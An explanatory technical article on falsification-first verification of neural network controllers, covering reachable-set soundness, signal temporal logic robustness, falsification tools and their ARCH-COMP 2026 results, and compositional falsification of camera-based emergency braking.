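# Falsification before verification: simulation search and sound proof for learned controllers

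## Why search for failures before attempting a proof

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, trained to control a physical system such as a car's brakes or a drone's rotors. To check whether it is safe, engineers can run simulations and look for a crash, or try to prove mathematically that no crash is possible. Falsification-first verification does both. A search program, the falsifier, first looks for concrete failures, and a verifier then attempts a proof wherever the falsifier found none. The reason for this order is what a simulation and a proof can each establish, which takes some definitions to explain.

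### The closed loop

The controller and the physical system (control engineers call it the plant) form a closed loop, because each one's output feeds the other. A list of numbers, the state *x*, describes the plant at one moment. An equation x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)) gives the rate at which the state changes under the control signal *u*. The network does not update that signal continuously. It takes time to compute an output, as Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, point out, so their model has the controller read its inputs at separate instants t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on, and hold its output constant in between:

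u(t) = Φ(y(tₖ)) for tₖ ≤ t < tₖ₊₁

Here *y* stands for the measurements (plus any reference value, such as a set speed) and Φ for the function the network computes. The control period is the time between two readings.

One example is a car-following problem from the benchmark set of ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), describes it in full. The six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of a lead car and of the car behind it. The lead car suddenly brakes. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons takes the follower's speed, the gap, the relative speed and two settings as inputs, and outputs a new acceleration command every 0.1 seconds.

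The *initial set* contains every starting state the safety claim covers. Here it is a box in which the lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2, and the follower starts at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. The *horizon*, the length of time over which the claim must hold, is 5 seconds, or 50 control periods. The *requirement* is that the gap never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. States that break the requirement make up the unsafe set.

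All of this applies only to a particular model, and small choices in the model, including how it treats time, can change whether a requirement holds. In another ARCH-COMP problem, a network must swing a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second and keep it there for another half second. Three tools proved that it does. A fourth, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously instead of holding its output constant between readings, and under that assumption a simulation from one corner of the initial set misses the range. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the pendulum's continuous motion with small straight-line steps and also lists the requirement as one that does not hold.

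### Simulations, reachable sets and soundness

A simulation takes one state from the initial set and computes its trajectory numerically up to the horizon. If that trajectory violates the requirement, the starting state is a *counterexample*. (Some systems also receive a signal from outside, such as a driver's throttle, and then the counterexample includes the signal.)

The *reachable set* at time *t* contains the state of every trajectory at that time. For the two cars, the reachable set at 5 seconds contains every combination of positions, speeds and accelerations that can arise from any start in the box. If no reachable set up to the horizon overlaps the unsafe set, the loop is safe.

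The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that computing these sets exactly is in general intractable for nonlinear plants with neural controllers. Verifiers instead compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set guaranteed to contain the reachable one. Xiang and Johnson justify this by noting that if Rₑ contains the reachable set R and does not intersect the unsafe set, then R does not intersect it either. A verifier that answers "safe" only on this ground is *sound*, meaning that it never answers "safe" when the model contains a violation. A sound verifier is not necessarily useful, since a program that answered "uncertain" to every question would also be sound.

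An over-approximation can include states that the system never reaches, as an invented example shows. Suppose a car brakes at a constant 4 m/s² towards a stationary obstacle, so that from speed *v* it needs v²/8 metres to stop. Suppose also that the reachable states at one moment lie on a line between "10 metres away at 8 m/s" and "14 metres away at 10 m/s". From any of these states, the car stops with at least 1.5 metres to spare. If a verifier stores sets as boxes, the smallest box around that line pairs every distance from 10 to 14 metres with every speed from 8 to 10 m/s. The box therefore includes a car that is 10 metres away at 10 m/s and needs 12.5 metres to stop. The over-approximation then includes a collision, even though no trajectory passes through this state.

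### What a failure and a pass can establish

A safety claim covers all trajectories, so one unsafe trajectory refutes it. In ARCH-COMP's double-pendulum problem, the tool CROWN-Reach refuted the requirement for one of the two controllers with a single simulation, which started with both angles and both angular velocities at 1.3. The only remaining step is to check that the violation is not a numerical artefact.

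Passing simulations alone cannot prove that a controller is safe, because the initial set is a continuum and any finite number of simulations leaves gaps between the starting states. A second controller could match the first along every simulated trajectory and still release the brakes somewhere in a gap. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that, for systems engineers can run but not look inside, proving that no failure exists may take a prohibitively large, possibly infinite, number of samples. A proven bound on how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart can extend the result of one simulation to a whole neighbourhood of starting states, but the proof then depends on that bound. Passing simulations may also support a statistical claim, which is weaker than a proof.

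A single run can refute the requirement only because the requirement has a deadline. No finite simulation can refute "the car eventually stops", since the car might stop after the simulation ends. A run in which the car is still moving after ten seconds does refute "the car stops within ten seconds", so course slides from the University of Pennsylvania group such time-bounded requirements with safety properties.

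Sound verifiers have the opposite limitation. When an over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, the cause may be a real failure or only the excess added by the approximation, and the overlap alone does not show which. Xiang and Johnson's algorithm therefore returns either SAFE or UNCERTAIN, never UNSAFE. Akinwande and colleagues likewise warn that an inconclusive result does not imply an unsafe system.

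The 2026 competition results contain a clear example of excess. A network must bring a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to a target altitude and keep it there. JuliaReach returned "unknown" for the full initial set and could prove the requirement only for a set a hundred times narrower in each of the six varying dimensions. Two other tools proved it for the full set. CORA took 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach, which first split the set into 1,024 boxes, took almost an hour. The controller was therefore safe in the model, and JuliaReach returned "unknown" only because its analysis was imprecise.

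The verdict on the spacecraft-docking problem was also "unknown", but no tool settled the problem as originally posed. Sasaki and colleagues report that CORA's simulations seem stable while its reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach completed a proof only after halving the range of starting velocities. The verdict alone therefore does not distinguish this problem from the quadrotor problem, which was resolved.

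### The pipeline in five steps

The main reason to search first is that a sound verifier can never return "safe" for a set of starting states that contains a counterexample, however long it runs and however tight its bounds become. One failing simulation therefore makes it unnecessary to attempt a proof for that set. Searching first is also practical because a falsifier only needs to run the system, whereas a verifier needs the plant's equations and the network's weights in a form it can analyse. How much time the search saves varies from case to case.

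The pipeline works on *cells*, pieces of the initial set, usually boxes. It may begin with one cell that covers everything.

1. **Search.** A falsifier simulates the closed loop from many starting states, usually guided by a score of how close each trajectory came to a violation.
2. **Confirm.** A second computation, with guaranteed bounds on numerical error, checks each apparent violation and discards those that do not survive.
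3. **Attempt proof.** A sound verifier computes over-approximations for the cells in which the search found no failure, and looks for overlap with the unsafe set.
4. **Split.** Where the proof attempt is inconclusive, the pipeline divides the cell and sends the smaller pieces, which usually have less excess, through the earlier steps again.
5. **Report.** When the budget runs out or no undecided cell is left, the pipeline outputs a map of the initial set with a label on every cell.

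For most benchmarks, CORA searches for failures before attempting a proof. It simulates random runs, rechecks any violating run with reachability analysis ("as simulations are not sound", its developers explain), and attempts a proof only if no run has failed. CLIPPER, the algorithm that Akinwande and colleagues introduce, uses nearly the same steps but attempts the proof first in each round. It computes bounds for a subproblem, then looks for a counterexample there, and splits the subproblem if neither step settles it.

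### Four labels for a cell

The final map uses four labels.

- *Proved safe*: a sound verifier has excluded every violation from this cell up to the horizon.
- *Falsified*: the cell contains at least one confirmed counterexample. It may contain safe starting states as well.
- *Wholly unsafe*: someone has proved that every trajectory from the cell violates the requirement.
- *Unknown*: there is neither a proof of safety nor a known counterexample.

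The braking car shows why "unsafe" needs two labels. If the obstacle is 30 metres ahead and the car brakes at 4 m/s², a car starting at 16 m/s needs 32 metres to stop and crashes, while one starting at 15 m/s needs about 28 and stops in time. One simulation at 16 m/s is therefore enough to label the cell of starting speeds from 15 to 16 m/s "falsified", even though nearly half the speeds in it are safe. The smaller cell from 15.6 to 16 m/s is "wholly unsafe" because every speed in it leads to a crash.

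That last statement is about *all* trajectories, so simulations can't establish it, just as they can't establish safety. It requires a proof, for example that the entire over-approximation lies inside the unsafe set at some moment. An engineer who reads "falsified" on the map as "wholly unsafe" will rule out starting states from which the controller works. A single counterexample is also little help in finding where a crash is certain.

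The *unfalsified remainder* is the set of cells whose status is still unknown when the pipeline stops. It can include both cells where a better verifier would have succeeded, like the quadrotor's, and cells with a failure that the search missed.

### Two research traditions

The search half of the pipeline comes from work on hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a car that changes gear. Researchers in that field write requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time. One requirement, used for a model of an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, is "The altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds". Corso and colleagues trace the numerical score that guides the search, called robustness, to work by Fainekos and Pappas in 2009 and by Donzé and Maler in 2010. Two toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, implemented the approach,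 and several current falsifiers build on one or the other. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight tools took part in the competition's falsification category. Entrants must submit the inputs that cause each failure so that the organisers can rerun them, and some submissions fail this check.

Proof methods for learned controllers grew out of two older lines of work, one on verifying neural networks in isolation and one on computing reachable sets for hybrid systems. Early methods either bounded the network's output or translated the network into a form that a hybrid-systems tool such as Flow\* could handle, then passed the result to that tool. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that these combinations often had large over-approximation errors. Xiang and Johnson's 2018 method, from this period,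 alternates between bounding the network's output and bounding the plant's next states. In their example, dividing the network's input set more finely gives visibly tighter results. ARCH-COMP has had a category for neural network control systems for eight years. The controllers in that category are still small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and several of its problems remain open.

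## How simulation search finds a failing trajectory

If a falsifier learned only "pass" or "fail" from each simulation, it would have nothing to guide its next guess until it happened on a failure. Robustness gives it more to work with. This number is positive when a trajectory satisfies the requirement, negative when it violates it, and close to zero when the trajectory barely passes or barely fails. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, accordingly state the search as a minimisation problem:

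minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over all starting states x₀ and input signals u

Here φ is the requirement, M is the simulator, and ρ is the robustness of the trajectory that M produces. If ρ is negative, the trajectory is a counterexample, so the falsifier can stop without finding the minimum.

### From a requirement to a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds requirements out of inequalities about the state. An inequality of the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0 is a *predicate*. For "speed is at most 120", for example, h is 120 minus the speed. Logical words and time-bounded operators then combine predicates into longer formulas, and each has its own rule for robustness at time *t*:

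- predicate h(x(t)) ≥ 0: the value h(x(t)) itself
- "not φ": −ρ(φ)
- "φ and ψ": the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- "φ or ψ": the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ)
- "always φ between *a* and *b* seconds from now": the smallest value of ρ(φ) in that window
- "eventually φ between *a* and *b* seconds from now": the largest value of ρ(φ) in that window

"If φ then ψ" means "not φ, or ψ", so its robustness is the larger of −ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ).

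As an invented example, take a car that starts 30 metres from an obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The requirement is "always between 0 and 4 seconds, the distance is at least 5 metres, and eventually between 0 and 4 seconds, the speed is at most 4 m/s". Sampling the run once a second gives these values:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 30 | 21 | 14 | 9 | 6 |
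| Speed (m/s) | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Distance − 5 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 − speed | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

The "always" part takes the smallest entry in its row, 1, and the "eventually" part takes the largest entry in its row, 2. "And" takes the smaller of these two values, so the robustness of the run is 1. If the car starts at 28 metres instead, every distance falls by 2 and the robustness becomes −1, which makes that start a counterexample. Between the two starts, the robustness drops by 1 for every metre the start moves closer, so a search can find the counterexample by moving the start in the direction that lowers the robustness.

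A program that computes robustness from samples misses whatever happens between them. The benchmarks in the ARCH-COMP falsification category therefore use a sample every 0.01 seconds.

### Reducing an input signal to a few numbers

A starting state is already a short list of numbers, but an input signal such as a driver's throttle can take a different value at every instant. To represent the signal as a short list too, falsifiers choose *control points*, a fixed set of times at which the search picks the signal's value. A rule fills in the rest, either by holding each value constant until the next point or by drawing a smooth curve through the points.

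Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through a case from the competition, a model of a car with an automatic gearbox. The requirement, AT1, is that the speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. They give the throttle seven control points and the brake three, evenly spaced over 50 seconds, so each candidate input is a list of ten numbers. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is about 0.4. The car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applies. With full throttle at all seven points, the speed reaches 120.2 within the 20 seconds, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the search has found a counterexample.

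The choice of control points also limits which failures the search can find. Seven throttle points over 50 seconds lie more than 8 seconds apart, so no candidate input includes a pedal press and release within two seconds. If the car fails only under that kind of input, a search over these ten numbers will miss the failure however long it runs. Adding points lets the search cover some of these inputs, but it also adds dimensions to the search. Corso and colleagues describe one compromise, in which an outer search chooses how finely to divide the signal in time and an inner search looks for the worst signal at that resolution.

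The competition has two rules for inputs. Under "Instance 1" entrants choose the shape of the signal themselves, within reason. Under "Instance 2" the organisers fix it, usually as a number of constant segments. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of search algorithm. One gearbox requirement, AT51, is that whenever the car shifts into first gear it stays there for 2.5 seconds. Khandait and colleagues report that uniform random sampling found a violation in only one run out of ten under Instance 1. Under Instance 2 it did so in all ten runs, after 20.5 simulations on average. The matching requirement on second gear was easier to violate under Instance 1, where random sampling took 4.1 simulations on average, compared with 74.1 under Instance 2.

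### Sampling and general-purpose optimisation

*Uniform sampling* draws every number at random from its range, simulates, and repeats. It uses robustness only to recognise a failure. If a fraction *p* of all candidate inputs fails, it needs 1/*p* simulations on average to find a failure, and the probability that *N* simulations all miss is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A failing region that covers 1% of the space therefore takes about 100 simulations to hit on average, but one that requires five inputs to lie in the top tenth of their ranges covers only 0.001% and takes about 100,000.

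*Simulated annealing* is a random walk biased toward lower robustness. From the current candidate, the algorithm picks a random neighbour and simulates it. If the neighbour's robustness is lower, it becomes the current candidate. If its robustness is higher by d, the algorithm still accepts the neighbour with probability exp(−βd), where β controls how much randomness remains. With β = 2, a step that worsens robustness by 0.5 has a 37% chance of acceptance, and with β = 10 the chance is below 1%. Accepting some bad steps lets the walk leave a local minimum that is not a failure. Inputs usually have bounds, so one variant picks a random direction, computes how far it can move before leaving the allowed box, and draws the step length from that range.

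*CMA-ES*, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the input space instead of a single current candidate. In each generation, it draws a batch of candidates from this distribution, simulates them, and ranks them by robustness. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the candidates with the lowest robustness and stretches the distribution along the directions in which they lie. If robustness falls along a diagonal, for instance when throttle must rise while brake falls, later batches spread out along that diagonal. Because the method uses only the ranking, multiplying every robustness value by 1,000 does not affect the search. Ties make the search less effective because candidates with equal scores cannot be ranked against each other.

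*Bayesian optimisation* spends more computation on choosing each simulation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all results so far and uses it to predict the robustness of each untested input, with a margin of uncertainty. The algorithm simulates the input that scores best on some criterion, such as the probability of an improvement, and then refits the model. Suppose one input has a predicted robustness of 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has 5 with a standard deviation of 4. The second has the higher predicted robustness, but it has roughly a 10% chance of being negative, while the first has practically none. This approach suits slow simulators but scales poorly with the number of dimensions and samples. Corso and colleagues describe a two-layer version that uses one model for the whole space and separate local models for promising regions.

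### The toolboxes

Most falsification research runs on a few toolboxes that combine a simulator interface, a robustness calculator and a choice of optimisers.

S-TaLiRo is a MATLAB tool that takes a model it can simulate, a requirement in metric temporal logic (a close relative of STL), and ranges for the starting states and inputs. It chooses candidate starting states and inputs by stochastic search, simulates them, and computes the robustness of the resulting trajectories. It returns a violating trajectory or, if the budget runs out, the sampled trajectories, including the one that came closest to a violation. Two entrants in the 2026 competition, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, are built on S-TaLiRo.

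Ψ-TaLiRo is its Python successor. Users can replace each part, including the optimiser, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built their own falsifier by adding a new optimiser to it. For the competition, Ψ-TaLiRo ran ConBO-LS, a form of Bayesian optimisation that joins all the requirements on a model with "and", tries to violate the combination, and drops each requirement once it has been violated. A second optimiser, Part-X, also estimates what share of the input space leads to failures.

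Breach takes a model, an STL requirement and a description of the input signal, which may consist of constant pieces, straight lines or pulses. Like S-TaLiRo it simulates, scores and searches, and it returns the trajectories with their robustness; it can also divide up a set of parameters. The competition tool ForeSee builds on Breach, and another, FlexiFal, uses it only to calculate robustness. (VerifAI applies a similar loop to systems with cameras.)

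### Where robustness misleads the search

All the guided methods above assume that a lower score means a candidate is nearer to failure. That assumption breaks down in several ways.

The gearbox requirements concern the gear number, which is always 1, 2, 3 or 4, so their robustness stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 over large parts of the input space. A small change of input there does not change the score, so the search has no slope to follow. ATheNA runs simulated annealing on a weighted average of robustness and a hand-written score, and for two of the four gear requirements it gives robustness a weight of zero. The hand-written scores did not solve the problem. Under Instance 1, ATheNA violated AT51 in five of ten runs, compared with one for uniform sampling. It violated the fourth-gear requirement in none, compared with three for uniform sampling.

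It can also jump. A slightly different throttle setting may make the gearbox shift at a different moment, and two runs that were nearly identical then diverge. A smooth statistical model fitted across such a jump predicts intermediate values that the system never produces.

Signals measured on different scales cause another problem. The requirement AT6a is "if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, then the speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds". To violate it, a run must keep the engine below 3,000 rpm and still reach a speed of 35 in the first 4 seconds. Suppose a run peaks at 3,400 rpm and reaches a speed of 30 in the first 4 seconds. By the rules above, the "not φ" part scores 400 and the speed part scores 5, so the robustness is the larger score, 400. Raising the speed from 30 to 34 lowers the speed score to 1 but leaves the robustness at 400, so the search can't detect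 the progress. Dividing each signal by its range would help, but engineers may not know the ranges in advance.

ForeSee addresses the scale problem with a tree search. A formula has the structure of a tree, and AT6a splits into an engine branch and a speed branch. ForeSee picks a path down this tree, computes a numerical score only for the part it has picked, and treats the other parts as true or false. It runs ten generations of CMA-ES on that score, records how well the choice worked, and picks again. This method, called Monte Carlo tree search, returns more often to branches that have done well but still tries the others occasionally. Under Instance 2, where uniform sampling and ForeSee searched the same kind of inputs, ForeSee moderately reduced the average number of simulations compared with uniform sampling, from 157 to 108 on AT6a, and from 472 to 252 and from 327 to 149 on two similar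 requirements.

### Searching a cheaper copy of the system

A single simulation of some models takes hours. *Surrogate* methods learn a fast approximation of the system, search it for failing trajectories, and use the real simulator mainly to check the results.

ARIsTEO simulates the real model once and fits a simple equation to the result. The equation predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. ARIsTEO then runs S-TaLiRo's search on the equation. When the search finds a failure, ARIsTEO simulates the same input on the real model. If the real model also fails, the search ends. Otherwise, ARIsTEO uses the new run to help refit the equation.

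FlexiFal uses a decision tree instead. It simulates a batch of inputs and trains the tree to predict robustness from them. Each leaf corresponds to a set of input ranges, such as "first throttle value above 80 and second brake value below 20". The tool looks for a leaf with a negative prediction, or the one nearest zero if there is none, and simulates inputs within its ranges. If none of them fails, it adds more data and retrains the tree.

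FReaK, which entered in 2025 but not in 2026, learns a surrogate whose equations are linear after a change of variables. This linearity lets FReaK compute the surrogate's reachable sets and solve directly for its least robust trajectory instead of searching by trial and error.

### Building an input step by step

The methods so far choose a whole input signal, simulate it to the end and get one number. This number leaves out much of what happened along the way, because "always" keeps only the worst moment. CRLFal, new in the 2026 competition, uses *reinforcement learning* to recover some of this information. A neural network, the actor, observes the system's current output and chooses the next piece of input. After each piece, a monitor uses the trajectory so far to calculate how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. This value is the reward. A second network, the critic,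 learns to predict the total future reward of each choice, and the actor uses these predictions to improve.

CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, violated AT1 in all ten runs after about 31 simulations on average, with a budget of 100 per run. This result doesn't fit the 2020 warning from Corso and colleagues that reinforcement learning may need many samples. Uniform sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA never violated AT1 under the same input rule, and Ψ-TaLiRo violated it in half its runs. However, CRLFal's developers submitted no results for the benchmarks with a neural controller, so its value for learned controllers is still an open question.

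### Language models that propose inputs

A language model can use the meaning of input names such as "throttle" and "brake", which a numerical optimiser treats only as columns of numbers. GLLMPro, the other new tool of 2026, sends OpenAI's GPT-5 a prompt with the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the robustness of earlier attempts. The model returns up to eight candidates at a time. A filter discards any that break the input rules or repeat an earlier test, and the simulator runs the rest.

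LLM-Falsifier, a tool by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, prompts a language model for one candidate at a time and gives it more feedback. The full prompt includes samples of the output signals from the last ten attempts and the *critical time*, the moment that determined the robustness value. In the braking example above, this is the fourth second. In experiments with GPT-5 nano, a small model, prompts containing only numbered inputs and scores led to a violation of AT1 after 25 simulations on average, and one run in ten failed. When the prompt also contained the requirement and the signal names, every run succeeded, after 1.4 simulations on average. The researchers could read the reasoning of a different model, which included the inference that exceeding 120 requires high throttle and low brake.

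With the larger GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier ranked first or tied for first on 14 of 21 requirements against the tools of the 2025 competition. On six requirements, the first simulation in every run was a counterexample. The number of simulations doesn't reflect the time the model took, which was 82 seconds per attempt on the gearbox benchmark. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so the model's training data may include discussions of them. The paper's limitations section does not address this possibility.

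The advantage disappears where names reveal little about causes. In one benchmark, a neural network holds a magnet in the air at a reference position, and that position is the only input. LLM-Falsifier found a violation of the benchmark's main requirement in one of ten runs, with a budget of 100 simulations per run. The small budget does not explain this result, because uniform sampling needs about 39 simulations on average to find a violation and so should succeed within 100 in more than nine runs out of ten.

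### Using sensitivity to steer the starting state

Robustness measures how far a run is from failure, but not which way to move the starting state. *NExG* (Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala, 2022) estimates that direction for closed loops with neural controllers. It trains a second neural network to approximate *inverse sensitivity*, the change in the starting state that would shift the state at time *t* by a given small amount. The training data come from simulating 40 random starts and ten close neighbours of each, then comparing how far apart the neighbours begin and end. Training takes about ten minutes per system.

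The search then goes as follows.

1. Simulate one run. Pick a target state *z* in the unsafe set and find the time *t* at which the run passes closest to it.
2. Aim for a point a fraction *s* of the way from the run's state at time *t* to *z*, and let the network estimate the direction in which the start must move.
3. Move the start in that direction. If it leaves the initial set, replace it with the nearest point inside.
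4. After *p* such moves, simulate again to correct the accumulated error. Repeat until a run violates the requirement or the budget is used up.

If the sensitivity were exact, each simulation would multiply the remaining distance to the target by 1 − *sp*. With *s* = 0.1 and *p* = 5, the distance halves each time, so reducing it from 0.39 to the researchers' threshold of 0.004 should take seven simulations. Their test on a three-variable system took seven. For a six-variable cruise-control system, the formula gives eight, and the search took ten.

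Goyal and colleagues also prove that the search converges at a similar rate when the network is only approximately right. They assume that nearby trajectories separate at a bounded rate, that the network's error is small, and that the initial state can move anywhere. In a chaotic system, the method can fail badly. The target state may also be unreachable from the initial set, so a failed search is weak evidence of safety.

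In a comparison over 250 runs per system, NExG usually needed far fewer simulations than S-TaLiRo. On one four-variable benchmark, S-TaLiRo used 95 of its 100 permitted simulations on average and mostly found nothing, while NExG found a violation after three. These counts omit the 440 simulations that NExG needs for training, so the comparison is fair only if an engineer reuses the trained network for many requirements on the same system. Such reuse is possible because the training does not depend on the requirement. NExG also handles a narrower class of requirements, essentially "never enter this region during this interval". The two methods can be combined. In one case where S-TaLiRo had failed after 100 simulations, the researchers gave its best run to NExG, and the fourth trajectory was a counterexample.

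### The 2026 competition

In the ARCH-COMP falsification category, each team runs its tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The competition report gives the falsification rate, which is the number of runs that found a counterexample, and the average number of simulations in those runs. Uniform sampling is the baseline.

The averages can mislead because they leave out failed runs. On a requirement that five cars in a line keep their distance, ATheNA averaged 47 simulations under Instance 2 and uniform sampling averaged 397, but ATheNA succeeded in three runs and uniform sampling in six. The conditions also differ between teams. ATheNA's developers wrote its scores by studying each model, while Ψ-TaLiRo's 1,500 simulations covered all the requirements on a model together, and its figures are carried over from 2025. Khandait and colleagues therefore do not name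 a winner.

The magnet controller is the benchmark closest to learned control. Its reference position may vary between 1 and 3 over 40 seconds. The main requirement, NN, is that whenever the magnet is too far from the reference, it comes back within two seconds and then stays close for one second. "Too far" means a gap of more than 0.005 + β × reference, with β = 0.03, which is 0.065 at a reference of 2. A variant with β = 0.04 allows a larger gap, so it is harder to violate. Another requirement, NNx, limits the reference to between 1.95 and 2.05 and prescribes how the magnet must move in the first three seconds.

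The table shows successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

| Requirement and input rule | Uniform sampling | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|
| NN, Instance 1 | 10 (38.6) | 10 (72.9) | 10 (366.9) |
| NN, Instance 2 (three constant segments) | 10 (277.2) | 10 (126.6) | 10 (75.9) |
| NN with β = 0.04, Instance 1 | 0 | 9 (326.1) | 0 |
| NNx, Instance 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

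For NN under Instance 1, uniform sampling was as reliable as the two guided tools in the table and faster than both. ATheNA also succeeded ten times, but it needed 198 simulations on average, and the organisers' checks did not confirm its results on this benchmark. The average for uniform sampling suggests that about one input in 39 fails, and guidance helps little when failures are that common. With three constant segments, only about one input in 277 fails, and both guided tools in the table were faster than uniform sampling.

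Guidance mattered most when β = 0.04. Under Instance 1, ForeSee found failures in nine runs, while uniform sampling had found none in 15,000 simulations. Under Instance 2, GLLMPro found failures in all ten runs, using 170 simulations on average, while ForeSee found them in five runs and Ψ-TaLiRo in none.

The results for NNx also depend heavily on the shape of the input. No tool with a result violated NNx under Instance 1, but uniform sampling did so in eight out of ten runs under Instance 2. LLM-Falsifier, tested separately under Instance 1, violated it with its first simulation in every run. The signal names cannot explain this, because the bare prompt with numbered inputs did equally well. LLM-Falsifier probably succeeded because language models tend to propose round numbers and the ends of ranges, which random sampling almost never hits exactly. ATheNA's hand-written score for NNx pushes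 the reference towards the top of its range, which suggests that failures lie there. Corso and colleagues describe an older algorithm, Las Vegas tree search, that favours extreme inputs on the assumption that they cause more failures.

Uniform sampling also did well outside the magnet benchmark. It found a counterexample in all ten runs on 12 of the 21 requirements that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare. Under Instance 1, it needed an average of 7.6 simulations to violate AT2, a limit on engine speed, compared with 9.7 for Ψ-TaLiRo and 179 for ATheNA. However, it never violated AT1 under either input rule, because a violation requires nearly full throttle with almost no braking, and such inputs occupy a small part of the search space.

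The 2026 results also understate what falsifiers can find, because FReaK did not take part. In 2025, under Instance 1, FReaK found violations of all three magnet requirements in every run, after an average of 2 simulations for NN, 31 for β = 0.04 and 192 for NNx. It also found a violation in all ten runs on a steam condenser with a neural controller, where no 2026 entrant with a result found one.

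## Searching systems whose learned part reads images

Every search described so far picks a starting state and, in some cases, about ten numbers that describe an input signal. When the network reads camera images, the images become part of the input too. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million values between 0 and 255, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. Nearly all of these images look like noise, so a search over pixels would run its simulations on images that no camera takes.

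Testing the network on its own doesn't solve the problem either. Slight changes to an image can make a classifier, a network that assigns labels such as "car", give a wrong answer with high confidence. But most wrong answers make no difference to the closed loop. For example, if a car also has radar that takes over at short range, a classifier that misses an obstacle 5 metres ahead does not affect the braking. Engineers also have no formula for "this picture contains a car", so they cannot write a requirement for the classifier as they can for a speed or a distance. They can write one for the closed loop, such as "the car never hits the obstacle".

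### An always-right and an always-wrong classifier

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) splits the search into one over the few numbers that describe the plant and one over images. The plant search comes first and shows which images are worth examining.

1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right. Use Breach to find the starting states from which the closed loop then satisfies its requirement.
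2. Replace it with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong, and repeat the search.
3. Keep the starting states that pass with the always-right classifier and fail with the always-wrong one. This is the *region of uncertainty*, where the classifier's answers decide the outcome.
4. Look for images that the real classifier gets wrong, using only scenes that belong to this region.
5. Put the real classifier back and simulate the full loop with one of those images to see whether the error causes a violation.

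The first two steps need no pictures, because the simulation gives the controller the right or wrong answer directly. Starting states that fail even with the always-right classifier point to a fault elsewhere, such as a car that is too fast and too close to stop. The algorithm also reports these as failures. If no image from the region causes a violation, the algorithm revises the region and tries again until the budget runs out.

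For the fourth step, the researchers describe each picture by three numbers between 0 and 1, which set a car's sideways position, its distance from the camera, and the brightness. A program turns each triple into a picture of a car on a desert road. The image search then covers a three-dimensional cube instead of one with 1.8 million dimensions.

The search draws points from this cube, records the classifier's output for each picture, and interpolates between the outputs to predict which other pictures the classifier will misclassify. It then compares these predictions with the classifier's outputs on new pictures and adds more points if the two differ too often. To cover the cube evenly, it uses sequences such as the Halton sequence, which in one dimension with base 2 begins 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8. Each new point falls in a gap left by the earlier ones, whereas random points tend to leave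 some areas empty and crowd others.

Two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, were each tested on 1,000 pictures. AlexNet usually recognised a car in either lane but often missed one in the middle of the road. On 300 new pictures, the interpolated predictions disagreed with AlexNet about 9% of the time and with Inception-v3 about 17% of the time, so the full simulation has to check each predicted error.

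### The emergency-braking example

In the test case, a car approaches a stationary vehicle, starting at 0 to 40 mph and 0 to 60 metres away. The distance between them must never fall to zero. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that range, the braking system depends on a camera and AlexNet to detect objects ahead, so the image search only needs to consider starting distances of 30 metres or more.

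One start in the region of uncertainty is 25 mph at 40 metres. This distance corresponds to a depth of 0.2 in the picture, by a conversion that the researchers set by hand. The interpolated predictions suggested that AlexNet misses a car near the middle of the road when the brightness is 0.2. Dreossi and colleagues therefore drew that picture and ran the full loop with it. The robustness was −24.60, which is a collision. They tested other starts in the same way:

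| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Robustness | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | yes |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | yes |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | yes |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | no |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | no |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | no |

In the last three cases the error was harmless. No simple rule based on speed and distance separates these cases from the collisions, so the method simulates the full loop for each candidate.

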